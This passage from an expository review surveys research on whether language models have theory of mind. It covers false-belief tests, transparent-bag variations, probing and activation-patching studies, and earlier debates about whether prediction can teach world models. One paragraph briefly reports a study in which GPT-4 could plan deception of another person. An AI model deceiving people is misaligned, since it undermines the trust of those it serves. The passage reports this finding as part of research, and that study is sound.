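The original story and its three controls each have a reversed version, which makes eight versions with two sentences to complete in each. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. A model that always repeats the label would pass the original version but fail when Sam looks inside or hears from her cousin. A model that always attributes a false belief to the character would fail all the controls.

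Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. After reading only that the bag contained popcorn, it predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction began to shift towards chocolate after the sentence about the wrong label, and it predicted chocolate with certainty after the sentence stating that Sam does not look inside.

He tested 11 models. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3 solved none of the 40 tasks. A large GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 5%, and two GPT-3.5 models, from November 2022 and March 2023, each solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as the average for six-year-olds in an analysis of 178 earlier studies. GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks.

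Studies of children rarely require 16 correct answers for a single task, so this comparison probably understates GPT-4's performance. The strict scoring greatly lowered the scores of weaker models. The GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

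The improvement since GPT-3 came much sooner than one would expect from Sap and colleagues' results. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so its score does not show what next-token prediction achieved alone.

### Transparent bags and a misleading label

Ullman (2023) quickly replied to Kosinski's first version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail so that the false belief should disappear. One story was about Sam's bag, and in the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

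| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% |
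| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably has not learned to multiply.

Kosinski replied that eight variations on two chosen stories could not show how often a model fails. He also included some similar changes among his controls. For example, GPT-4 answered correctly when the cousin told Sam about the popcorn, while GPT-3.5 had failed when a friend did.

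GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the transparent bag, the model correctly favoured popcorn. An earlier version of his paper reported the opposite, apparently because he had typed two spaces between two sentences instead of one. The wording of the cat stories may have misled the model, because Ullman kept a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The sentence is true even if John can see the cat through the side of the box, but it suggests that he is mistaken.

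Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested Ullman's changes systematically and found that GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 when the container was transparent. Both models were right only 18.8% of the time.

### Minds or physical facts?

A model could fail this test because it doesn't understand what people believe, or because it doesn't realise that people can see through a transparent bag. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, separated these explanations by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 stories in which a woman is delighted to find a container and the model has to choose which of two foods she loves eating, and collected 20 answers per story.

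| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Instead, she visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| Instead, she recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |

Spelling out the physical fact made no difference to GPT-4's answers, which improved greatly only when the story added that the woman recognized the contents. The last two rows show that this improvement can't be explained just by a longer story or by any mention of her thoughts. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails to infer that someone who sees a thing will recognize it.

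Keller and Eisenmann think these errors come from a limited model of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag, and not from an inability to represent beliefs. But inferring that someone who sees an object knows what it is requires understanding minds as well as objects. Once the story says that the woman recognizes the contents, the model has little left to infer about her belief. The results therefore suggest that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge when the story stated it, but often failed to infer that knowledge when the story did not.

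Some of Ullman's changes are not trivial for people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave versions of them to 757 people, who failed on half. The GPT models also did poorly. Either group might have stuck to the familiar plot or overlooked the physical change, and the test doesn't show which. Failing one of these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind, unless people reliably pass the same story.

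*PNAS* published the final version of Kosinski's study in 2024. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a comment in the same journal, argued that researchers should first rule out simpler explanations, as they do with animals. Pang and colleagues suspected that developers had trained newer models specifically on false-belief tasks, because performance had jumped suddenly. They proposed the transparent container as a test, since a model trained this way would predict a false belief wherever the plot resembled those tasks. They also called for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects.

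Kosinski seems not to have replied in print, but he had already accepted part of the point in his paper. He considers exposure to stories about false beliefs inevitable and central to his argument, and notes that children also seem to learn from such stories. Pang and colleagues offer no direct evidence of special training, and a model that had only read many ordinary stories about mistaken people might also fail tests with transparent containers.

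### Irony, hints and social blunders

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize irony and understand hints, such as "It's a bit hot in here" from a friend who wants the window open. In another test, called strange stories, the test-taker explains why a character says something that isn't literally true. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a story in which a girl doesn't thank her mother for cooking her favourite food, and the mother says, "That's what I call politeness!"

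The last test uses faux pas, or unintended social blunders. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

The researchers gave each test to three models 15 times and to about 50 people.

| Test, compared with people | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B |
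|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | equal, near perfect | equal, near perfect | equal, near perfect |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | similar | worse |
| Strange stories | better | similar | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

Most of these tests were publicly available, so the models might have memorised the answers. But the researchers also wrote new stories for every test except irony, whose items were not public, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the originals.

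The faux pas results were misleading. The expected answer is that Lisa did not know, but the GPT models usually replied that the story did not give enough information to tell, which is literally true. When the researchers asked whether Lisa more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time. They attribute its original answers to caution, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make unsupported claims.

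Llama-2's high score, by contrast, came from a bias towards attributing ignorance, which happened to be the right answer throughout the original test. The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that she knew, suggested that she didn't, or gave no hint. People and both GPT models changed their answers accordingly. Llama-2 answered much the same when the remark suggested knowledge as when it gave no hint, and it claimed that every story contained an offensive remark.

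Cristina Becchio, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that the whole team had been convinced the models would fail. She said this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence of surprise than the doubts Sap and colleagues published beforehand.

Strachan and colleagues also question whether a false-belief story is equally hard for people and machines. A person has to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is, which is what makes the test hard for a child. A language model may have no perspective of its own to suppress, and so could pass without that ability.

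### Longer stories and newer models

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses a program to generate new stories about people who move between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly when a five-event story followed the familiar plot, but on random stories of the same length GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%. Familiarity with the plot probably helped them.

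In a later version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models about one person's beliefs about another's. Suppose Bob, Charlie and Alice meet in a hallway, and the two men watch Alice go to the library. Charlie later meets her again while Bob is elsewhere, and then Alice moves again, alone. Bob doesn't know about these later events, so he thinks Charlie thinks Alice is in the library. The researchers compared these questions with ones that have the same answer but don't mention beliefs, such as: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?

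In stories of 100 events, every model did worse on the question about beliefs than on the question about events. GPT-5.4, a much later model, scored only 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4. Getachew and Saparov infer that tracking minds is harder for models than tracking events. But the question about events specifies which meeting to look for, while the question about beliefs requires the model to work that out, so the comparison also measures the difficulty of an extra search. Twelve students each answered 50 questions about stories from the same setting and averaged 96%, though not necessarily on the hardest kind.

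*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before they answer cope better with reworded prompts and altered stories. It attributes the improvement to greater robustness in finding the answer, so the improvement may not reflect a better understanding of minds in particular.

### Two stories with the same logic

All these tests compare a model's answers with the right ones. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers are consistent with each other. They argue that a theory of mind is a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Someone who has one can predict an action from a person's thoughts, infer the thoughts from the action, and do both in unfamiliar situations. They require the theory to be coherent, but not to match the human one.

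In their first setting, Jason stands next to a box, and there is a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, but he can't see inside, so he has to rely on what he believes. If he likes apples, dislikes oranges, and believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, he should walk to the basket. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, and its predictions agreed best with a simple model of human reasoning that took beliefs, desires and effort into account.

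The second setting, a film festival, has the same logical structure. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. If Jason likes action, dislikes romance, and believes that the earlier film is a romance and the later one an action film, he should wait. Each fruit problem has a corresponding film problem, so a model that applies the same principles to both should make matching predictions.

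GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also gave it Jason's action and asked what he believed or wanted. Its answers about beliefs correlated fairly well between the settings (0.78), but its answers about desires hardly did (0.18).

GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. If m is the mental state to infer, a is the action and n is Jason's other mental states, then a consistent reasoner should follow

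P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) P(m)

Suppose a model gives Jason a 90% chance of walking to the basket if he dislikes oranges and a 10% chance if he likes them, and assigns equal prior probability to the two preferences. If he then walks to the basket, the model should assign a 90% probability to his disliking oranges. GPT-4o's inferences did not meet this standard. They also failed a more lenient test, which required only that the beliefs and desires it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had observed.

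Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a single causal model of minds. The results support this, but less firmly than the title of their paper suggests. Waiting 85 minutes and walking 50 steps may not be equally burdensome, so a sensible person might not give matching answers either. The researchers did not test people on the two settings. The box was also the right prediction in 85% of the fruit problems, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. The failures within a single setting are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on comparing fruit with films.

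The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues more generally, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that language models cannot learn causal relations at all, so they cannot have a causal theory of minds. If he is right, no language model should ever pass a test like this one. Muchovej and colleagues leave open the possibility that a future model might pass one.

They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly but have not checked, so it is unknown whether newer models that reason before answering would be more consistent. They also examined only GPT-4o's answers, not whether its activations represent what Jason believes.

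### Acting on what others believe

Answering a question about Maxi's belief is different from using that belief to decide what to do, such as where to hide the chocolate from him. Strachan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models could reason accurately about beliefs but struggled to use that reasoning to make decisions. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could plan deception, which requires a model to make someone else's false belief part of its own plan. In one example, a burglar asked where something was.

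Games test this over many decisions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models and 67 people played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. The employee should work when expecting an inspection and shirk otherwise. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. The table shows average earnings per round with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked the model to predict the employer's move before choosing.

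| | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the second prompt, earned about as much as people. All other combinations earned less. In rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than a separate group of 184 people.

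Sohail and colleagues believe the second prompt helped by making the models reason about the opponent, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek predicted them at chance level and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more than before, so accurate predictions cannot explain their improvement. The models also had an advantage in the comparison with people, because they received a written history of earlier moves, while people had only three or four seconds for each choice.

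## How models keep track of what characters believe

Researchers have used probes and interventions on models as they process stories like Maxi's, because test scores alone cannot show whether a model that predicts where he will look has represented his belief.

### A character's belief and the facts

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers added a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk, or that it contains oat milk, and gave the text to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained two linear probes on the output of each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other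 to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Many attention heads, in all but the earliest layers, contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a small group in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy.

The best heads must already combine, to some extent, the milk named in the statement with whether Noor saw the swap. If they recorded the two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if all four are equally common. A linear probe could not turn "mine" and "theirs" into black and white in Othello for the same reason.

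To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed its most informative heads towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false", and did the same with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table shows how often each model then answered questions about the characters' beliefs correctly. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| | Mistral: saw the swap | Did not see | Both | DeepSeek: saw the swap | Did not see | Both |
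|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Push in a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Push towards the false belief | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing these activations doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, so they affect its answers. DeepSeek became more accurate on false beliefs but less accurate on true ones, and the share of stories where it got both right hardly changed. The push seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer as if characters were mistaken, regardless of what they had seen.

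The direction that Zhu and colleagues found using questions about beliefs also helped with other questions. When they applied it, Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30% to 40%. But both models had failed most of the false-belief questions before the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how a successful model solves them.

### One story, step by step

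In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories that their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, already handled correctly. In one story, set in a busy restaurant, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container and the cup the second. In layers 20 to 34, these labels are in the activations at the characters' names and the containers.
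2. The model copies the labels of each character and container to the drink that goes with them. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" contain "second character" and "second container", along with the drink's own label, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels to the last token, where it has to produce the answer. Attention finds the drink with the same two labels and retrieves "second drink".
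4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that label to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other presented later by the owner to get the coat back. The procedure resembles the one Llama-3.1 70B uses for A-B-A patterns, which also converts words to roles and back.

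The strongest evidence for the last step comes from activation patching. In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The question is the same, but the correct answer, "tea", is now the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the copied activations contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

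Now suppose the model is asked what Bob believes the cup contains. No drink has both Bob's label and the cup's label, and the model is instructed to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something. But if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee". The model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, then uses this label at later words to retrieve information about the observed character. That information is probably Carla's order label, though stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

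The researchers tested this part by transplanting activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations for only the visibility sentence had no effect, nor did replacing those for only the question and answer. Replacing both made the model name the drink instead of answering "unknown", as expected if information from the two places has to match.

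Each experiment used 80 examples. In most of these stories a character lacks information, whereas Maxi holds a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report, however, that the mechanism also generalises to the collection that contains Noor's story. A more serious limitation is that the stories state who can see whom, so the model did not have to infer this from details such as a glass cupboard.

Much of the procedure is not specific to beliefs. The first two lookbacks could also be used to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" Only the visibility lookback deals with what a character could know.

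### What language statistics explain

The best-known false-belief results come from closed models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 open-weight models from five families, with answers from 613 people for comparison. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "garage" and "fridge". They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, and varied the order of the places so that a model could not succeed by always picking the first or last one.

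In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether David had seen the move. The average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. One of the best was the base version of OLMo 2 13B, so next-token prediction alone was enough to reach this level. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher.

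Trott and colleagues also asked whether language statistics could account for people's answers. For every model, knowing what the character had seen helped predict those answers even after taking into account the model's probabilities for the passage, so the probabilities did not fully explain them. The model that best matched people explained 26% of the variation in their answers across passages.

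The result shows that these models learned less about beliefs from text than people know. Models might still be able to learn the rest from text, since larger models did better and the researchers excluded the strongest closed ones.

Language statistics could, however, explain why both people and models named the garage more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get". The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. A likely reason for the effect is that speakers tend to say David "thinks" something when he may be wrong and "knows" it when he is right. A model can learn this pattern from text without working out what David saw.

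### How belief tracking develops during training

The developers of OLMo 2 released its training data and copies of the models from many points in training. For *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched the data, found none of the test stories, and then gave the stories to four sizes of OLMo 2. The table shows the share of answers that named the old location (the garage in David's story) at the end of the main next-token training, converted from the paper's accuracy figures. A perfect reader would give the old location 100% of the time when David is away and 0% when he watches.

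| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get", David away | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "goes to get", David watching | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| "thinks", David away | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "thinks", David watching | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

The 13B model is correct 94% of the time on false beliefs with the word "thinks", but it gives the same answer 81% of the time when David has watched the move, so the first figure alone overstates how well it tracks his beliefs. The wording "goes to get" is a more informative test, because with it the model names the garage 44 percentage points more often when David is away than when he watches. The largest model distinguishes the two situations with either wording, but it too relies heavily on "thinks".

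Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed that the word itself affects the answer by changing the activations of the instruction-tuned 7B model. They computed the average difference between its activations for "thinks" and for "goes to get". When they added this difference to the activations for passages with "goes to get", the model named the old location more often, which made it more accurate when David had been away but less accurate when he had watched. Subtracting the difference for passages with "thinks" had the opposite effect.

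OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to track beliefs. It scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training tokens, but needed 12.5% to do better than chance on a false-belief test. Across the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, later training to follow instructions reduced the effect of wording, while training for reasoning increased it. But the researchers compared only probabilities for the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out any steps first.

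Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on less than a tenth as much text. Even the 12B Pythia model stayed at chance on the belief questions, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, towards the end of training. The researchers did not test the 32B version. Belief tracking therefore seems to need both a large enough model and a lot of training text.

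They also tested whether the 13B model could follow the events of a story. It learned to report an object's first and last locations, and who had moved it, before it improved on questions about beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on knowing the facts. But the model was bad at saying who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the person who moved it later. In the wine story, it would name Marta instead of David, although David's ignorance matters only because he left the wine in the garage.

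The model also confused one character's knowledge with another's. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge. Yet when the passage ended with where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the old location. It favoured that location more strongly when David had been away, although his absence should not affect what Marta believes. A system that kept a separate record of each character's beliefs would not make this mistake.

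### Beliefs and implied meaning

A model with a general capacity for modelling minds should use it for more than stories about hidden objects. Understanding irony or a hint also involves working out what a speaker believes and wants. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the same components for both kinds of task.

Across 48 open models, scores on theory of mind and on implied meaning correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted scores on implied meaning better than general language scores did. Some other shared ability could still explain this pattern, so the researchers looked inside 20 of the models.

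The researchers searched for units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to control stories. One control story is about an out-of-date bus timetable, which misrepresents the world as a false belief does, but involves no mind. They then set the selected units, at most 1% of the total in each model, to zero.

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and implied meaning, but switching off the same number of units that had hardly distinguished the two kinds of story lowered it almost as much. On the scale of the statistical model, accuracy on theory of mind fell by 0.25, of which only 0.06 was specific to the selected units. For implied meaning, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. The specific effect came mainly from three of the eight methods for selecting units.

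The researchers had also predicted that switching off the selected units would impair understanding of implied meaning more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly support this. Switching them off also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow which objects are where as a text describes them changing. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared components suggestive. It supports an overlap between theory of mind and understanding implied meaning, but part of that overlap may be the ability to keep track of a story.

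### A model of minds or a model of stories?

These findings could mean that language models have learned a general way to represent minds, which they apply imperfectly. The best evidence for this is that some attention heads combine what happened with what a character saw, and that steering those heads changes predictions about actions as well as beliefs. The findings could also mean that models have learned to track people, objects and events in text, along with habits of language such as using "thinks" for mistaken beliefs. The errors about Marta and the results on entity tracking favour the second interpretation, at least for open models of this size. The lookback mechanism is consistent with both, since people also need to remember who put what where before they can work out who is mistaken.

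Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text that excludes the standard false-belief stories. If the model still passed false-belief tests, familiarity with the plot could not explain its success. But it might still have learned only to track events, so a second test would have to distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking other facts in a story.

Noor's story could provide such a test. Suppose she tells the customer that the pitcher contains oat milk. She is making an honest mistake if she missed the swap, but lying if she saw it. Researchers could use questions about what is in the pitcher to locate the activations for her belief, then transplant them between the two versions of the story. If the first interpretation is right, the transplant should change the model's judgement of whether she lied and its prediction of what she will do next, but not its answers about the actual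 milk or about outdated timetables. If the transplant changed only the answers to questions like those used to locate the activations, or disrupted the timetable answers just as much, that would favour the second interpretation. None of these studies ran this test.

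## Earlier arguments about what prediction could teach

Years before anyone looked inside a language model for representations of a character's beliefs, researchers disagreed about whether prediction could teach a network such things. One argument was that the networks of 2018 were too weak, which someone could disprove by building a stronger one. Another was that no amount of text contains the necessary information, which is much harder to test. The same author often made both arguments.

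### Prediction as compression

In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of artificial intelligence. A program that predicts a text well can also compress it well, because the higher the probability p it gives a token, the fewer bits it needs to store that token (about −log₂ p). Next-token training minimises the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. Mahoney argued that a program could predict text as well as people do only if it had the knowledge people use, including grammar, facts and common sense. In 2006 Marcus Hutter founded a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

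The Hutter Prize counts the decompression program as part of the compressed file, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. Ordinary next-token training penalises wrong predictions but not the number of parameters, so a large model can lower its loss by learning a huge number of specific rules where the prize would favour a short general one. In the networks that learned modular addition, weight decay partly compensated for this by penalising large parameters.

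OpenAI's 2017 network for Amazon reviews gave the argument some experimental support. It was trained to predict characters, and one of its units came to track the reviewer's opinion. The researchers suggested that this might happen generally in large networks trained to predict the next step of their input, and the later results on Othello boards and release dates fit that suggestion. But a reviewer's opinion affects the wording of almost every sentence in a review, while few sentences in ordinary text depend on someone's false belief about where an object is.

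In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models falls steadily as they grow. If data and computing power are not the bottleneck,

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore lower the loss by about 16%. That May, after OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out what he called the scaling hypothesis. He argued that larger networks with more data and computing power would develop ever more sophisticated abilities, because at some point these become the easiest remaining way to reduce the loss. Grammar comes early because it helps with every sentence, and reasoning comes late because few tokens depend on it. Kaplan's formula supports only part of this. It predicts how far the loss will fall, but not which abilities will make it fall.

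### A detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on the review network, later explained the idea with a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on one of the last pages. To predict that name, a model would seem to need to follow the clues, alibis and motives. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Sutskever's more general claim that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network learns about the world by predicting text.

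Suppose there are five suspects. A model that can only list them gives each name a probability of 0.2, so its loss on the culprit's name is 1.61. A model that solves the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, so training rewards solving the case.

But a model can also learn the genre's conventions. The murderer is seldom the obvious suspect, usually appears early and rarely dies halfway through. If such heuristics give the right name a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Solving the case would then reduce the loss on that one token by another 0.41. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.000004 per token, a very weak incentive to learn to reason about clues. A defender can plausibly reply that the same reasoning helps with many other texts, but the argument then depends on how often reasoning beats heuristics, which nobody knew in advance.

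Neural networks had often relied on heuristics before. Mitchell describes a network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. One could test for heuristics in the detective novel by changing a single clue so that somebody else is guilty. A model that relies on the conventions of the genre would still name the original culprit. Ullman's stories with transparent bags work in much the same way.

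In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because they cannot remember enormous numbers of specific rules. If she is right, a larger network might be under less pressure to find the abstraction. Li and Webb's experiments provide a small example. Their smaller network used a symbol-like code as soon as it became accurate, while the larger one first found a statistical solution. However, larger models have generally been better at tracking beliefs.

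### What infants know

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues doubted that prediction alone would be enough. They argued that people learn quickly because they have an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology from infancy. By about two months, for example, infants expect objects to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other.

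"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" compared people with a DeepMind network on the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of play, the network scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. A later version reached 96% of the gamer's score but still needed far more practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have to be retrained.

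Lake and colleagues used an example from psychology to show why a list of cues might not be enough. One person walks towards a box and another blocks the way, which looks like hindering. If the box contains something harmful and the first person doesn't know it, the second is helping. If the first person knows and wants it anyway, the second is being paternalistic. A learner could store a separate cue for each case, but it would keep meeting exceptions, whereas a model of beliefs and goals covers them all. Lake and colleagues thought it unclear whether a complete representation of agents and goals could emerge from networks "trained in a purely predictive capacity".

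They left open whether infants are born with this knowledge or learn it, and whether machines could learn it. They did not claim that engineers must build it in. They were more definite about scaling, suspecting that gradually adjusting a fixed network might never produce such representations, however much data it had.

The experimental evidence counts partly against that claim. Some attention heads in Mistral, a fixed network, combine what happened to the milk with what Noor saw. But the 13B version of OLMo 2 confused Marta's knowledge with David's, a mistake one would expect from a list of cues. For physics, Lake and colleagues proposed that a network trained on bouncing balls should also handle different numbers of balls and differently shaped boxes. The network that predicted orbits but not forces failed a similar test. Lake and colleagues' point about efficiency also stands, since language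 models train on vastly more words than any child hears.

### Outside the training examples

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, based his main objection on an experiment from 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks also copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 1111 (15), they would answer 1110 (14). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place, and learning to copy the other digits had not taught them to copy that one. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond those examples, and he recommended combining the networks with symbolic programs.

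Marcus qualified most of his ten criticisms with the words "thus far", so later successes do not automatically contradict them. Some were specific enough to test, such as his claim that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could use a newly defined word sensibly after seeing one example with a different invented word. Marcus also considered training without labels, such as having a network predict the next frame of a video, and saw no progress there towards open-ended inference. This is the closest he came to a forecast about learning from prediction, and later language models are strong evidence against it.

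His claim about going beyond the training examples is harder to judge. Llama-3.1 70B copied the right fragment in patterns it could not have memorised, which looks like the ability his networks lacked. Attention helps because it applies the same copying operation to any word, whereas his networks had to learn each digit separately. But every fragment was already in Llama's vocabulary, and the network for addition modulo 113 could not process a number it had no symbol for. A critic can always describe the training data broadly enough to include a success, so the claim is testable only if someone says beforehand what counts as outside the training data.

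### Causes and correlations

Marcus also objected that neural networks learn correlations without representing causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had given this problem a mathematical form. Suppose records show two switches, A and B, that are always both on or both off, each half the time. Either A controls B or B controls A. Write do(A on) for somebody turning A on, as opposed to merely finding it on. Then

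P(B on | do(A on)) = 1 if A controls B

P(B on | do(A on)) = 0.5 if B controls A

The records look the same in both cases, so more records would not help. Pearl ranks questions about interventions above questions about correlation, and questions about what would have happened otherwise above both. In 2018 he described deep learning's achievements as curve fitting.

Pearl's result is mathematical, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can show whether it limits language models in practice. Besides records like these, text contains sentences such as "I turned off A, and B went off too", along with laboratory reports, repair manuals and explanations. A model can learn from them which switch controls the other, because somebody has already intervened. Pearl's result therefore limits what a language model could discover from passive records alone, but does not prevent it from learning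 causes that people have written about. A model that can run programs or carry out experiments is not restricted to passive records.

### The octopus

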